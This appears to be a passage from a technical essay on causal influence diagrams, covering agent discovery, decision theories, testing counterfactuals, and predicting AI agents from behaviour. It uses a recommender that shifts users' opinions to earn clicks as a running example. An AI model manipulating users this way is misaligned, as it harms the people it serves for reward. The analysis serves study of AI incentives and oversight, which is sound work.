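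When a policy randomises, the probability of each decision doesn't determine what the agent would have done in the same case after a different observation. In a SCIM, the policy determines this by specifying how the agent uses its private randomness. Hammond and colleagues instead let the policy specify only the probabilities, and assume a separate, independent random draw for each policy and each observation.

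An agent might call heads half the time whatever it sees. In a SCIM, it can use the same private coin toss after either observation, so changing what it sees never changes its call. If it used an independent toss for each observation, changing what it sees would change its call half the time. The choice between shared and independent tosses doesn't affect which variables have response incentives. If some optimal policy in a SCIM never responds to a variable, we can fix its private randomness at one value to get an optimal policy that doesn't randomise and still never responds to the variable.

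### Using mechanisms to find the decisions

So far we have assumed that we know which variable is the decision. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues use changes to mechanisms to identify it. They reason that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

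Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. Its position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. The arrows are D → X → U. We can change the mechanisms and work out what the mouse should do:

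| Change that the mouse knows about | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| The ice sends the mouse the wrong way with probability 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| A coin toss determines the mouse's position | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| A coin toss determines whether it gets the cheese | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

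The mouse's policy responds to the mechanisms for both X and U, so there are arrows from both to the policy node. To tell what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it, Kenton and colleagues look for *terminal* arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of Y to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's rule still responds to Y's rule when we stop Y from affecting anything downstream.
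2. V's rule stops responding to Y's rule when we stop V from affecting anything downstream.

V is then a decision and Y is a utility. The arrow from U's mechanism to the policy passes the first test because nothing is downstream of U. It passes the second because, once a coin toss determines the mouse's position, moving the cheese gives the mouse no reason to change its policy. The arrow from X's mechanism fails the first test because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice if its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. So D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither.

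The experimenter can run the full algorithm without knowing any of the arrows in advance. For each pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, the experimenter holds all other nodes fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow from it to the second if the second changes. The experimenter then applies the two tests to the arrows between mechanisms. Although the idea concerns what an agent would have done, the algorithm requires only the results of interventions.

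To change a mechanism in practice, one could put the mouse through many trials with the new ice or the new cheese location until its behaviour settles. A change in a single later trial, which the mouse cannot learn about, is an intervention after the policy choice.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct graph under five assumptions. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule. Each agent must respond optimally to every such change, after every possible observation. Only the rules for decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. Each agent's decisions must be able to affect its own utilities, and no two agents may share a utility.

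The remaining assumption is that the agent always breaks ties the same way. Otherwise the mouse might happen to switch sides when we moved the cheese, even though a coin toss determined its position. The arrow would then fail the second test, and we would miss the decision.

The requirement to respond optimally is demanding, since a mouse that never noticed the changes would look no different from the rock. It also makes the result depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way, because the training process adapts to a new environment but a finished policy usually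 doesn't.

The result also depends on which variables we include. If we left the cheese out of the graph, the algorithm would classify the mouse's position as its utility.

### When the utility adapts too

Mechanism nodes also expose a weakness in the graphical tests for incentives. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper proposes stopping a recommender from manipulating users by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The graph then has no path from the posts to the reward through the user's actual later opinions, which rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

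Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Suppose its developers trained it on past clicks, and that political posts averaged 1.8 clicks, including those due to shifted opinions, while apolitical posts averaged 1.5. The model predicts more clicks for political posts, so the recommender shows them. If political posts had never shifted anyone's opinions, they would have averaged only 1 click. The model would then have predicted more clicks for apolitical posts, and the recommender would have shown those instead.

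The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how posts change opinions, although no path in the original graph shows this. The influence runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for the reward, and then to the policy. A user model built differently might not have this problem, but the original graph would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests only when no mechanism other than the agent's policy depends on another mechanism. Everitt and colleagues accept a similar condition in their later post on incentives.

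### Decision theories as different interventions

A mechanism may also depend on the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws an arrow from the mechanism for the person's decision to the mechanism for the prediction, and distinguishes decision theories by what each one does to the graph.

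Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision. Taking one box is evidence of a policy that the predictor probably foresaw, so it has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision, which cuts its link to the policy. The choice is then no evidence of what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy, which changes the prediction as well as the decision, so taking one box has the higher expected value.

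Two more problems further distinguish the theories. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the person would take only that box on seeing it full. In the other, a person plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy running the same source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

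| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Causal, but choosing a policy before seeing anything | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last two theories both intervene on the policy without taking the current observation into account, but they differ on what the intervention changes. On the ordinary physical view, changing one agent's policy does not affect its copy. Functional decision theory treats the policy as the output of the shared code, so changing it affects every agent that runs the code.

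These disagreements arise here because something in the world besides the agent's decision depends on its policy. They don't arise in a SCIM with one decision. There, once we know what the agent has observed, its decision is linked to its utility only through the decision's effects, so conditioning and intervening give the same expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues expect agents that follow different decision theories to face different incentives. But functional decision theory requires knowing what would happen if the same code produced a different policy everywhere, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find this out from experiments.

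## Whether counterfactual claims about agents can be tested

A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable would have changed the decision in the same case. To check this directly, we would have to watch the agent decide the same case twice, with and without the change. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objects to such reasoning in general. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, or check assumptions about it, yet the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting the effects of a treatment, and potentially misleading.

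In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), he instead treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which we use outside data to help make our own decisions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) continues the dispute, describing the approach to treatment decisions proposed by Pearl and others as "dangerously misguided".

Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, take the milder position of accepting counterfactuals, but only from one hypothetical world at a time. Their graphs split a treatment node into the treatment a person would have taken and the treatment the experimenter assigns. Such a graph can include a person's own choice together with the outcome under the assigned treatment, but never one person's outcomes under two treatments. They deliberately left out such pairs of outcomes because even randomised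 experiments generally reveal only single-world distributions.

Richardson and Robins mainly object to the assumption that background variables are independent, which SCIMs also make. This assumption implies cross-world independence, which no experiment can test. They prefer a weaker model in which background variables may depend on one another in ways that randomised experiments can't detect. The weaker model still gives the same answers to single-world questions. They show in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023) that a reformulation of Dawid's theory matches their graphs.

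Carey concedes that the objection applies to response, instrumental control and impact incentives, which all involve cross-world quantities. He thinks this matters little when we only use the graph to rule incentives out. But measuring an incentive's strength from realistic data would require independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

The graphical tests can also fail. Richardson and Robins note that a missing arrow can mean either that a variable has no effect on any individual or only that it has no average effect on the population. The tests for incentives require the first meaning, but experiments can support only the second. Suppose the switch from the fair-coin family reverses the light in every case. The light is still on half the time in either position, so a modeller might omit the arrow from the switch to the light after a million trials and wrongly rule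 out a response incentive on the switch. Knowing that no wire connects the switch to the light would be a better reason to omit the arrow.

### Testing the same thing again

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals are no more mysterious than scientific laws. When a resistor carries 2 amps at 6 volts, Ohm's law implies that the voltage would have been 12 if the current had been 4 amps. We can test the law by passing 4 amps through the resistor later, even though we can't pass both currents through it at once.

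Pearl applies the same idea to a person who took aspirin and whose headache then went away. He interprets the question of whether it would have gone away without the aspirin as a prediction about the person's next headache. We could test that prediction by recording how the same people respond to aspirin over many headaches. The test requires their characteristics to stay the same, which he also considers testable.

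This works for the switch and the light if the hidden wiring stays the same for a while. We flip the switch and see whether the light changes. As a check, we also leave the switch alone and see whether the light stays as it was. But if something redraws the wiring before every trial, we can't learn anything about one trial from the next. Lawns and headaches are somewhere in between, since a person's sensitivity to aspirin may last for years while the cause of a particular headache doesn't.

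Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because a mistake in a counterfactual conclusion is harmless unless the conclusion has practical consequences, and we can use those consequences to test it. This argument overlooks consequences that cancel out, as when a recommender reverses every user's vote but leaves the election result unchanged.

We can test some counterfactuals without repetition. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete characterisation of those whose probabilities we can infer from experiments. For example, no experiment can show how a particular sprinkled lawn would have done in the same season without water, but we can infer the probability that it would have been healthy. Nothing in the model links the sprinkler's setting to the soil, so this probability is 0.1, the usual rate for unwatered lawns. The answer depends on response types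 only when we also learn that the sprinkled lawn was healthy.

### Giving different mechanisms different inputs

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which counterfactual distributions we can physically sample rather than calculate from other data. They assume that a case can go through each mechanism at most once. Giving a patient the same drug again counts as a new case, because the patient may have developed a tolerance. But one variable often feeds into several mechanisms, and an experimenter can sometimes give each mechanism a different value of that variable.

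In one example, a government suspects that an automated camera system is more likely to issue speeding tickets to cars of certain colours. Colour could affect tickets directly, through the software, or indirectly, because other drivers and pedestrians react to a red car in a way that changes its speed. Auditors film a blue car and recolour it red in the video. The car drove as a blue car would, but the software receives footage of a red one.

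The chance of a ticket for such a video is a nested counterfactual, like those in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Ordinary randomised trials can't determine it in this example, but the auditors can measure it by editing enough videos.

There is a simple test for how far this method can go. Suppose an experimenter can choose a separate input for every arrow in the graph. We list every variable that the counterfactual depends on, along with the conditions under which we need its value. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the experimenter can sample the counterfactual exactly when no variable appears under two different conditions. We can apply this to the earlier examples:

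| Incentive | What we need from a single case | Can we sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Response incentive on the switch | The agent's report with the switch up and with it down | No, the report appears twice |
| Impact incentive on opinions | Opinions under the optimal policy and under the baseline | No, opinions appear twice |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Clicks on political posts, with the opinions that apolitical posts would produce | Yes |
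| Instrumental control incentive on the display | Whether the light under one decision matches the display under the other | No, the light appears twice |

The claim in the third row is easier to test than Carey's concession suggests. He lists the joint distribution of utility with and without the effect on opinions, which would require observing the same user's clicks under both conditions. But the definition compares only two averages, which we can measure in separate groups of users.

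Setting up the experiment is a harder problem, because users normally form their opinions from the same posts they click on. An experimenter could show people apolitical posts for a month and then count clicks on a single political post, provided that one post isn't enough to shift their opinions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* warns that a counterfactual with a precise mathematical definition may still be impossible to test by experiment.

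A "no" in the table means that we can't sample the quantity directly, though we may still be able to calculate or bound it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, give an algorithm that finds every counterfactual we can calculate from a given set of counterfactual samples. They also establish a limit on what any physically possible samples can determine without further assumptions about the functions. They derive bounds for some quantities beyond this limit, and their simulations show that counterfactual samples tighten such bounds.

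These samples can also improve decisions, which counts against Dawid's view that counterfactuals are unnecessary for that purpose. In another 2025 example, a woman wants to stay within her daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like, and on 70% if she ignores her inclination. She succeeds on 75% if she notes her inclination and then chooses the best device given that inclination, and on 80% if she also logs in on a random device to see which advertisements appear before she chooses.

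### When the case is a program

Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. The college wants to know whether applicants of one race who pass the first screening but fail the second would still have failed the second if they had been of another race. The designers can send the same CV to the two models under different names, each suggesting a different race. (This works only if the name is the sole clue to an applicant's race.)

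In nearly half of 1,000 simulations that trained the models with ordinary interventional measures of fairness, the disparity on the counterfactual measure exceeded 5 percentage points. Models trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the requirement.

But both models are programs, so the college could also break the at-most-once rule by running the scholarship model twice on the same CV, changing only the name. If the model involves no chance, the two runs show both outcomes for one case.

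Programs that do involve chance usually generate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers again. Suppose two programs simulate the switch and the light. Each begins by drawing a number u between 0 and 1:

| | Light with the switch up | Light with the switch down | Up, then down, with u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | On if u is below 0.5 | On if u is below 0.5 | On, on |
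| Second program | On if u is below 0.5 | On if u is 0.5 or more | On, off |

With fresh seeds, each light is on half the time, whichever position the switch is in. With the same seed, flipping the switch never changes the light in the first program and always changes it in the second. Rerunning a program with the same seed therefore shows what its light would have done had the switch been in the other position, which no experiment could reveal about a real light.

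This answers a question about the program, but not about whatever it simulates. Both programs fit everything an experiment could show about a real light, and the programmer may have chosen between them without noticing. When there are several possible outcomes, even the order in which the code lists them can change the result of a rerun without changing any probability.

How the program uses its random numbers also matters. Suppose a recommender's simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, and showing political posts uses up one extra number. Every later step then gets a different number than it did in the original run, so a simulated user might fall ill in the rerun for reasons unrelated to the posts. The programmer can prevent this by giving each variable its own sequence, as a SCIM gives each variable its own background variable.

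Reruns are most useful for finding out how a particular trained agent responds to its inputs. They can't be done with the people the agent deals with, because people have no random seed to reuse. A rerun alone also can't establish an incentive, because an incentive concerns every optimal policy and a rerun tests only one.

### What else would the language model have written?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. have each modeled this process as a structural causal model using the Gumbel-max mechanism, which uses a random number for each possible token.

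We can find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, or with altered weights, by generating the text again with the same random numbers. If nobody recorded them, we have to infer them from the original text. Many sets of numbers could have produced that text, so the answer is a probability distribution over possible texts. As with patients' outcomes, the answer also depends on which mechanism we choose for turning random numbers into text.

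*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that these token-level answers are often unsuitable for agents. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead.

| Option | With the bear | With the lion |
|---|---|---|
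| 1 | Face it | Act cautiously |
| 2 | Hide | Face it |
| 3 | Run away | Act cautiously |

If the model gives each option a probability of 1/3 in both situations, the scores are the same, so the same random numbers select option 2 again. At the token level, then, an agent that hid from a bear would certainly have faced a lion. More generally, Pona and colleagues point out that observing a token always raises its counterfactual probability, even if the token means something different in the new context.

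Their solution is to add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the observed meaning and the original context to update the background variable for meaning.
2. Use the updated background variable to find the probability of each meaning in the new context.
3. Turn meanings back into actions, weighting each action by how likely the model is to choose it and how likely it is to have that meaning.

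If the agent's caution carries over completely, options 1 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2 with the lion. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not its internal scores.

How much carries over to the new context depends on how we model meaning, because these formulas carry over only the background variable for meaning. If the action and its context completely determined the meaning, we would learn nothing in the first step, and each option would keep its ordinary probability of 1/3. The modeller therefore has to attribute some of the chance in the agent's behaviour to meaning itself. The number of categories also matters. Pona and colleagues warn that too few would hide important differences and too many would make the results hard to interpret.

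They compared their method with that of Ravfogel and colleagues on short biographies, Reddit comments and decisions in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games for testing social behaviour. The categories included whether an action in a game was meant to cause physical harm and what job the person in a biography had. These came from expert labels, trained classifiers or a second language model. In one biography, the token-level method failed to keep the original profession after an intervention on how the model represented gender.

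In all three settings, the abstract method's answers were closer in meaning to the original text, and to one another, than the token-level answers were. This is good evidence that the method works as designed, but answers can be consistent in meaning and still be inaccurate. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the background variable gives back the model's ordinary probabilities. The same is true of the token-level method, so no amount of ordinary output from the model could show which method is right. If we know a program's sampling code and seed, we can find out what it would have printed by running it again. But before we can work out what a cautious agent would have done, we have to decide what counts as the same caution in a new situation.

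### What an agent has to know

Perhaps we could avoid these problems by using the agent's own causal model. Carey discusses a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of interventions. Designers might hope to extract this knowledge and use it to measure or change the agent's incentives.

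Suppose healthy grass is worth 1 to a gardener, and we vary the cost of running the sprinkler. A gardener who waters whenever the cost is below 0.8, and never when it is above, acts as if water raises the chance of healthy grass by 0.8. But given that increase, this policy is right whether water ruins the grass in one season out of ten or never does, so the gardener's behaviour doesn't reveal which is true.

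The same limit applies to any SCIM whose utility is an ordinary variable in the model. Models with the same graph and probability tables agree on every intervention, so the same behaviour is optimal in all of them even if their response types differ. An agent can therefore be perfectly robust without knowing which model is correct, and the theorem implies only that it has interventional knowledge. Carey adds that there is less reason to expect agents to have answers to cross-world questions, because such questions describe situations that cannot occur.

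He also doubts that real systems meet the theorem's condition, since none responds well to every possible change. Even an agent that has the knowledge may store it across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or modify it.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what we can infer about an agent from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it acts as if it were maximising expected utility in some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. We then move the agent to an environment where someone has fixed another variable, and try to predict what it will do.

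In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure is good in 40% of patients, whichever treatment they receive. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Here are two internal models that fit all the observations:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
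|---|---|---|
| Observed share who do well | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed share who do well and have good blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share who do well with the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share who do well with the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one with the second model would choose treatment 0. We can't tell in advance which it will be.

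Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for ruling out a decision d*. If the agent observes nothing before choosing and utility lies between 0 and 1, we can rule out d* when an alternative d satisfies

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_{d*}(z) × E_{d*}[Y | z] + 1 − P_{d*}(z),

where Y is utility and z is the value at which someone fixes the variable. The second drug changes nothing for patients who already had good blood pressure, so their outcomes stay the same. The left side assumes the worst for everyone else under d, and the right side assumes the best for everyone else under d*.

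In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule out treatment 0. We can't rule out treatment 1 either, since its best case is 1. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure to begin with, and those patients had done well at the same rates as before, the worst case for treatment 1 would have been 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 would have been 0.55, so we could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

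Both internal models contain a hidden trait that affects blood pressure as well as the response to treatment. If we knew that the agent's model was a SCIM with no such trait, we could predict its choice from the observed success rates among patients with good blood pressure. These are 0.5 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1, so the agent would choose treatment 1. But we would then be assuming something about the agent's beliefs as well as about the world.

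Bellot and colleagues are more pessimistic about harm and fairness. They report a proof that we can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an agent believes its decisions to be. In the earlier example, where a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, an agent that maximises survival makes the same choice whether it believes the treatment's expected harm is 0 or 0.2.

A harm-averse agent's behaviour could reveal more. Suppose we know that an agent subtracts expected harm from the survival rate, and it must choose between this treatment and a harmless one with a survival rate of 75%. If it chooses the harmless one, it must believe that the other treatment's expected harm is at least 0.05. But if it has learned only from survival rates, it has no evidence for that belief.
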